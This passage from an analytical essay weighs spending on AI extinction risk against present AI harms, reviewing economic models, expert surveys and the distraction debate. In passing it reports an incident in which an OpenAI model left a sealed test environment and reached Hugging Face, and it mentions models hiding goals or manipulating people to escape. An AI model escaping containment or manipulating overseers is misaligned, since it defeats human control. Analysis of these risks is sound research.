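| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
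| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The figure of 180 comes from dividing $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000. Jones lowers it to about 120 in the baseline, because people will have fewer years left when the danger comes and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. He also assumes an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The second and third inputs are guesses, since nobody has measured how far spending can reduce the risk.

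In the baseline case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and rises to 23.2% if it starts at 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount is 5.9%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

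The 8.1% is an average over imaginary societies that each know their own risk and how well their spending will reduce it. It is not a recommendation for a real society, which has to choose one sum without knowing either.

### The risk at which spending falls to zero

By Jones's approximation, a society should spend nothing when the effectiveness of spending multiplied by willingness to pay is less than one. In the baseline, effectiveness is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, which is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP. The product is 3, so spending is worthwhile.

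Willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, so the product falls to one when the risk falls from 1% to about 0.33%. Without the approximation, Jones's formula gives about 0.24%. Below that level, the best amount to spend is zero, even though everyone's life is at stake.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, while domain experts put it at 1.1%. Under Jones's formula and baseline inputs, the superforecasters' figure implies spending nothing over the next decade. Spreading the experts' figure evenly over the years to 2050 gives a risk of about 0.4% a decade, just above the minimum that justifies any spending.

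The true floor may be much higher, because Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life he uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula in the March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although people would lose consumption for ten years.

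Counting all ten years raises the minimum risk that justifies any spending tenfold, to about 2.4%. The best amount to spend would then be zero at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, and it would also be zero in many more of the simulations. If the risk over the decade were 5%, the best amount would still be about 8% of GDP. Very large spending is therefore easier to justify at the probabilities that many AI researchers give than at Jones's cautious baseline.

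Both versions of the floor depend on the assumption that the first dollars spent achieve very little. In the baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes half of the removable risk. The first $1 billion would then lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 9 million. If returns are logarithmic, the first billion could achieve far more, and a small programme could be worthwhile well below the floor.

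### A programme with a price

Shulman and Thornley avoid the question of how much the first year's GDP would achieve by starting with a list of projects. The list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. Their argument has six steps:

1. The projects would cost the U.S. government less than $400 billion over ten years.
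2. They would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. Each American's risk of death would therefore fall by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
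5. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
6. The benefit is greater than the cost, so the government should fund the projects.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations or people in other countries. Several countries sharing the cost could also justify projects that are too expensive for one. For example, a $1 trillion project that cut the risk by 0.1 points wouldn't be worth the cost to the United States alone, but it could be worth it to a coalition.

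Most of the inputs are conservative estimates, but step 2 has little support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, a reduction in risk of at least 0.1 percentage points. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but a sceptic could just as easily suggest 0.01.

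The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates into a risk of 1.85% per decade, so the programme would have to remove about a thirtieth of the total. But about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for biological threats. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over a century, or about 0.3% per decade, so the biological projects would have to cut that risk by a fifth to reach 0.06 points on their own.

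Covid-19 provides another argument for the biological projects. It cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the projects would cost. This is much better evidence than the thought experiment because it relies on a disaster that has already happened.

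AI has no such record, so the AI projects have to pass the test separately. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for them. With the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by about 0.0015 points. What this requires depends on the size of the risk:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe in the decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
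|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 1 in a million | Not worthwhile even if it removes all of it |

If the risk is 1%, the AI projects could be hundreds of times less effective than their supporters hope and still be worth funding. If the risk is one in a million, $10 billion would be too much, but a $10 million project would be worthwhile if it removed about 1.5% of the risk. A government that thinks the scenario is extremely improbable can therefore still justify a small research programme, if that programme would reduce the risk enough.

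Dividing cost by benefit shows that a project is worth funding if each $1 billion lowers the chance of a catastrophe within the decade by at least 1 in 650,000. Shulman and Thornley assume that their programme as a whole would lower it by 1 in 400,000 per $1 billion, which is more than 20 times as effective as the first billion in Jones's baseline. Better evidence about what safety work achieves would do more to resolve the disagreement between the two estimates than a better estimate of the value of life.

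### Paying to remove the risk completely

Economists made similar arguments long before the recent advances in AI. Jones credits Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) with using the value of life to show that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks.

The largest recent estimates come from Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine that AI has taken over the world's main decisions and will make everyone enormously rich if its goals are compatible with human welfare. They calculate how much of its consumption a society would give up, every year forever, to be certain of that outcome.

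| Risk after an AI takeover | Share of consumption people would give up each year |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |

With both chances in the second row at 1% instead of 10%, people would still give up at least 10% of consumption.

The 87.5% comes from a formula. If *p* is the chance of immediate extinction, people would accept keeping only a fraction *e*<sup>−*p* × (*a* + *g*/*ρ*)</sup> of their consumption in exchange for safety. Growth after the takeover, *g*, is 30% a year and the discount rate, *ρ*, is 3%, so *g*/*ρ* is 10. The term *a* measures how much better life today is than death, and the published results imply a value of about 10.8. With *p* at 10%, the exponent is −2.08, so people would keep 12.5% and give up the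 other 87.5%.

Almost half of the exponent therefore comes from the assumption that consumption will grow by 30% a year forever. The rest depends on how poor people would have to be before they were no better off than dead. A value of 10.8 puts that point at about one 47,000th of today's consumption. If that point were one hundredth of today's consumption, and consumption grew at only 1.75% a year, people would still make a very large sacrifice to avoid the same 10% risk, giving up about 40% instead of 87.5%.

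At small probabilities, willingness to pay falls almost in proportion to the risk. With Growiec and Prettner's own settings, people would give up about 2% of consumption to remove a 0.1% risk, and about 0.002% to remove a one-in-a-million risk. In the United States, 0.002% of consumption is roughly $400 million a year.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. Their figures only weakly support this, because they are prices for removing the risk completely, which no known research programme can do. The probabilities also apply only after a takeover, so someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely has to multiply them by its chance. The figures also rest on the assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) identifies in this kind of work.

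A society could also avoid the risk by not building the technology. Growiec and Prettner find that moderately risk-averse people should accept a chance of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%, even in return for growth of 30% a year. Above that level, they would be better off without the technology, if they could be sure that nobody else would build it.

### Adding future generations

All these estimates leave out most of the people who might ever live. Nick Bostrom and others argue that this is a huge omission, because the number of future people could be enormous if humanity survives. If their lives would be good, and a future with more good lives is better, then extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

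Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then save a million future lives on average, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. At $10 million a life, a government that counts future people should be willing to pay $10 trillion for that cut, about a third of American GDP. Many estimates of the future population are far larger than a trillion.

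Shulman and Thornley object that a policy based on this argument would place too heavy a burden on people alive today. A government that followed it might build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world, pay researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley also think the policy would lower existential risk only slightly more than one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would already fund the best projects.

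Part of their reasoning is that projects make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The risk of such a catastrophe is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would lower that risk by half a percentage point. But if better monitoring had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

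Ord replied that caring about future people doesn't commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice. Most people believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, but still think there are limits to what a government may demand from one group to help another. Ord's own proposal is a modest one, to raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

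This is a good reply to the claim that concern for the future must lead to extreme policies, but it is less useful for setting a budget. One of the chapter's authors answered that a government can't use moral limits to decide how much risk reduction to require for each $1 billion, but it can use cost-benefit analysis. The government could still include in that analysis whatever its citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American would give $5 a year, for example, it could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors rebuild.

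Thorstad makes a different objection in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it tends to be less valuable, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. People who think the risk is high usually conclude instead that reducing it is extremely valuable.

In the simplest version of the argument, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* ÷ *r*, because at a constant risk humanity can expect 1 ÷ *r* centuries, including this one. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the reduction is worth *f* × *v*.

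Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century. Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it starts at 20%.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and then falls:

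| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Greater wisdom or wealth might lower it somewhat, but new technologies could bring new dangers. However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that advanced AI itself would end the dangerous period.

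*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant level of risk describes AI poorly. Nuclear war could happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a single dangerous transition. If people survived it, much of the danger would be over, and a benevolent superintelligence might also protect them from other threats. It suggests, as a personal judgement, a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

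If there were even a 5% chance that the risk would fall from 20% to 0.01% after this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about ten centuries of human life on average, a hundred times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against anyone who assumes that a long future will follow if we survive this century, but weaker against someone who is unsure whether it will. It doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today.

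Jones also tries a middle position between ignoring future people and counting trillions of them, which is to count one future generation, equal in number to the people now alive. Each new life counts twice as much as the remaining life of an average adult, so the total value at stake triples. The best share of GDP to spend rises by less, from 15.8% to 29.5%, because each further dollar removes less risk and is harder to give up. If the calculation counts all ten years of lost consumption, adding this generation raises the share from zero to about 3%.

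### What research can use this year

A society's willingness to pay is the most it should give up for a reduction in risk. A sensible research budget also depends on what researchers could do with the money. One percent of American GDP is $310 billion a year, roughly 300 times what the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety plans to give in 2026. At $1 million a year for each researcher, including computing power, that sum would pay for 310,000 researchers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since, but most of the 310,000 would have to leave other work and learn the subject first.

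Jones doesn't suggest how to spend so much, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. The article's suggestions include paying for computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats who could negotiate treaties. Jones's model assumes that a dollar achieves as much in the first year as in the tenth, which is unlikely if a field has to train people before it can use the money.

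Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in the Covid pandemic was lost business, and very little went to researchers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be slower development, with people waiting longer for new medicines and higher incomes. That could cost several percent of GDP even if the research budget hardly changed. Figures like Jones's may therefore be more useful for judging whether a slowdown is worth its cost than for setting the size of a grant programme.

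A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI without making it much safer if researchers learned little in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the pace of AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In the model, safety research uses the same computing power that makes AI more capable, so a developer has to choose how to divide it.

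For this year's research budget, a government could fund every project that seems likely to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 650,000 for each $1 billion spent, including the training of researchers. If it found $2 billion worth of good proposals, it should spend only $2 billion, even if its citizens would pay $300 billion for a programme that worked.

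## Whether present harms are more pressing, and whether attention is taken from them

Many critics of work on extreme AI scenarios care more about what the money and attention could do elsewhere than about the sums involved. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and armies use it to direct weapons. The critics think these harms are more pressing than an extinction that may never happen. Some also argue that talk of extinction makes present harms worse by drawing attention away from them.

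### The case for putting present harms first

We can identify many of the people AI is hurting today. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview with Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those whose lives AI systems already threaten or harm. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, similarly argues that AI is already killing people in war because it increasingly directs weapons with little human oversight.

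People can also trace many present harms to their causes. If a bank's AI rejects women more often than equally qualified men, an auditor can compare the decisions, look for the fault in the training data and check whether a new version narrows the gap. Researchers can't study an AI takeover this way because none has happened.

Feedback on results makes later work more effective. Suppose a funder tries ten ways of preventing AI fraud, each at the same cost. One prevents 100 frauds and the other nine prevent 10 each, an average of 19. If the funder can count the frauds prevented, it will put all further money into the best method and prevent more than five times as many per dollar as it could expect to without knowing which method works best.

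There is also a duty to people who have already suffered a wrong. A government that cuts off someone's benefits because of a faulty algorithm owes that person the money, even if it could do more good by spending it on something else.

This duty falls on whoever did the wrong, so it gives no guidance on how a foundation that has wronged nobody should divide its budget. A preference for helping people who are suffering now isn't a reason to choose AI harms in particular. A donor with that preference should compare work on biased algorithms with the best health programmes, which save a life for about $3,000.

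If a catastrophe is near, it matters less whether we can identify the victims. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe in 2035 are alive today, including nearly everyone in the groups Whittaker lists. Her objection is stronger against arguments that rely on trillions of future people.

Work on present harms has the advantage of better evidence, but how much this should change priorities depends on the size of the extreme risk. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and some present harms could easily be worse. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Work on a present harm that kills 8,000 people would then need a 10,000-fold advantage in tractability and neglectedness combined to be equally valuable. Most problems probably fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, so better evidence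 alone is unlikely to make up the difference.

### From the *Nature* editorial to the critics of 2026

In June 2023, after several leading scientists warned that AI could destroy humanity, the journal *Nature* published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price reports that it compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

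Price's "big bang, low bar" principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the extreme risk. But the complaints about investment and executives could be true even if that risk is real.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Their posts received extensive coverage, and several critics responded.

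The science writer Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that fraud, AI-generated child pornography, breaches of artists' copyright and political deepfakes need urgent legislation. He thinks many people who warn of extinction are sincere, but cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's point that their warnings may create a smokescreen for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

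He also thinks talk of "rogue" AI lets companies avoid blame. In one incident, an OpenAI model meant to stay in a sealed test environment got into the data platform Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* added that the real argument was about framing rather than probabilities, because the industry had set the terms of the debate.

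Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, rejects the extreme scenario itself, telling Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* that "magical machine gods don't exist". She interprets the warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't, and she connects this message with companies' plans to sell shares and win defence contracts. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses AI leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

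The business professor Ethan Mollick takes a milder view. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he fears the subject leaves no room for other topics, such as AI's effects on jobs and schools. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, but was glad Coxon's posts showed what people inside the companies are thinking.

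Some of the critics' arguments depend more than others on the size of the risk. If Gebru is right that superintelligence is a fantasy, money spent on controlling it is wasted, even if it takes nothing from other causes. The forecasts and measurements of late 2026 make that position hard to defend, though they leave more room for doubt about whether superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. Mollick's complaint could be right even if Hubinger's 10% estimate is accurate, because a 10% risk of extinction would still not justify taking *all* the attention.

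Companies' financial motives are a reason to discount what their executives say about the danger, but a poor reason to dismiss Coxon, who was attacking his former employers, or academics with no stake in an AI company. Ball is right that journalists should have asked how Hubinger arrived at his number. But a funder who agrees with Ball about framing still has to decide how large the risk is.

### Testing the distraction argument

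The distraction argument combines an empirical claim, that talk of extreme risks reduces the attention or money that present harms receive, with a normative claim, that present harms ought to have that attention or money. Either could be true without the other. If a warning about extinction took an hour from a parliamentary debate on deepfakes, that would be a mistake only if the hour would have done more good in the deepfakes debate. Present harms could also receive too little attention even if nobody mentioned extinction.

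Swoboda and colleagues turn the empirical claim into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI does today.
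3. It therefore distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase than talk of extinction, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that the alarm caused the investment, and some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

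Executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions for years, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. This shows that executives don't need talk of extinction to be influential, but it doesn't explain why some AI executives talk up the dangers of their products, which makes Gebru suspicious.

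The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company could do either of these things and still prefer to talk about the distant future. The wave of coverage in September 2026 began with an employee who resigned in protest, so it is hardly an example of companies steering the discussion.

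The evidence on legislation is better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and on companion chatbots. This is more direct evidence that concern about catastrophe didn't prevent legislation on a present harm, although California might have passed more laws on present harms without that concern.

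Premise 2 assumes that more attention to one subject means less for the other, which isn't always true. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. Warnings about extinction then raise the total to 30 hours, of which 12 are on present harms. Present harms now receive 40% of the committee's time on AI instead of 100%, but two more hours than before. If the total had risen only to 20 hours, the same 40% share would have given them two hours fewer. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about existential risk rose, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

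They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. This is a fair conclusion about the argument they reconstruct, but present harms can also lose attention more directly. A news programme has a fixed length, so ten minutes on Coxon leave ten fewer for fraud. This is Mollick's complaint, and it doesn't depend on investors, executives or politicians. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the reasoning.

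It is harder to tell whether AI safety has taken money from work on present AI harms. Donors could have spent their much larger AI safety budgets on other causes, but a foundation that stopped funding AI safety might well choose vaccines or malaria nets over research on biased algorithms. The growth of AI safety funding therefore doesn't by itself show that work on present harms has lost money.

### What the experiments tested

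Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individuals. In three online experiments totalling 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

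*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that headlines about existential risk made study participants more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about present harms. The participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

With this many participants, the experiments probably would have detected a large distraction effect. For example, if each of the three experiments had four equal groups, each group would have 900 people. If the headlines had cut the share of people worried about present harms from 50% to 43%, a comparison of two groups would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

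But participants can worry about both kinds of risk without giving anything up, while legislators have to decide which bill gets a hearing, graduates have to choose one job, and foundations have to divide a limited budget. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing years of coverage. The review treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

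*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, who could each claim expertise in several fields. About 46% claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals, compared with 37% in unfair discrimination and 35% in disinformation and surveillance. Concern about rogue AI evidently hasn't drawn all the specialists away from other fields. However, these specialists may not be typical, and a single survey can't show whether people have been moving from one field to another.

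### How experts rank present and extreme risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, the experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

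Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something like a global collapse of democracy. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The five risks with the highest average severity were AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. False information, a familiar present harm, averaged 3.44 out of 5, barely below the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities.

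When the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). AI that pursues its own goals wasn't among the top five on either measure. The experts therefore don't seem preoccupied with it, though some may have counted it under dangerous capabilities.

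Risks with the same average severity can differ greatly in expected deaths. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm, the third level, which means at most 99 deaths. Another has a 50% chance of causing negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people. Both have an average severity of 3, but the second would kill at least 500,000 people in expectation.

The catastrophic level is also very broad. At $10 million a life, the threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Human extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people but counts as the same level. The study is useful for comparing dangers over the next few years, but it can't show whether extinction deserves more effort than a severe financial crisis.

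The experts then assumed that organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and they expected every risk to become less severe. The table gives the chance of a catastrophic outcome for five of these risks.

| Risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic efforts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
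| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Even with these efforts, experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. They put environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, about the same as dangerous capabilities. The figure for environmental harm is less reliable than most, because experts rated only risks in their own fields and just 34 claimed expertise in this one.

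Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't separate tractability from initial severity, so the risks that fell most aren't necessarily the best ones to fund. A risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%. The experts may also have assumed that some safeguards were already on the way. Comparing relative falls partly adjusts for the different starting points, but the experts could still have imagined different policies for each risk, and nobody asked them what the policies would cost. A policy that cuts one risk by 10 points for $100 billion could be a worse use of money than one that cuts another by 2 points for $1 billion.

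The experts may also be more worried than other people who know the subject. Many volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that trained forecasters might give better-calibrated probabilities.

### Measures that help with both

Some researchers think that those who study present harms and those who study transformative AI should work together. Price's main reason, which he takes from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, is that present decisions may limit later ones. He also thinks working together would reduce wasteful specialisation, and credits Sætra and Danaher with similar points.

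*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can themselves make an existential catastrophe more likely. For instance, AI-generated propaganda might increase hostility between great powers, adding to the existential risk that Ord attributes to war between them. The paper presents its analysis as only a first step and doesn't estimate the size of these effects.

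The Hugging Face incident is a clearer case for joint work. Mitchell treats it as a failure of ordinary security, while Coxon cited it on television when asked how AI could lead to extinction. Either interpretation is a reason to seal test environments better, have staff watch the tests, and report problems promptly.

Restrictions on autonomous weapons would protect people in today's wars and might also make it harder for a future AI system to do physical damage. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the second benefit would last, since a superintelligent system might manipulate people into giving it what it needed.

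Gebru's preferred remedy, holding companies liable under existing laws, would help less with extreme risks than with present ones. A fraud victim can sue, and a large company can pay. But if each life is valued at $10 million, even a company worth $1 trillion could pay for only a tenth of the damage from a disaster that killed a million people. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Saeri and colleagues suggest adding measures that take effect earlier, including regulation, monitoring and compulsory insurance.

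Another approach is to make society more resilient, so that less depends on stopping every dangerous system or user. The experts in the Delphi study considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. A bank that can detect intruders and restore its records quickly is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy, which would be worthwhile even if the chance of an AI takeover were negligible. These defences would do much less against a system that had already taken control of the institutions meant to respond.

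Some critics argue that measures like these make separate work on superintelligence unnecessary. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, the argument goes, so we don't need to devote much effort to AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that learning which failings matter most may require studying those scenarios. Someone designing a sealed test environment, for example, needs to know how a very capable model might try to get out.

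### Where a choice remains

Some work helps with only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which could reduce discrimination but might do little about existential risk. Mollick's proposals for jobs could help millions of workers without making an AI takeover less likely. Research on whether an advanced model is hiding its goals may not help someone wrongly refused a bank loan.

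Lawmakers face a similar choice. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. A law limited to the largest models will miss many of the systems that banks and employers use, but extending it to every system may leave inspectors with more than they can check properly.

Joint projects aren't always the best choice. Suppose a specialised project would do 10 units of good on either present harms or extreme risks. A joint project that does 6 units on each is better, because it does 12 in total. But if the joint project would do only 4 on each, for a total of 8, a funder should choose a specialised one, even though the joint project would please people concerned about each problem.

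A regulator with money for one more employee might have to choose between an auditor of lending and hiring systems and an engineer who tests the most advanced models. Suppose the auditor would prevent harm equivalent to 10 deaths over a career, while the engineer would remove one millionth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The regulator should then hire the engineer only if that risk is above 1 in 800.
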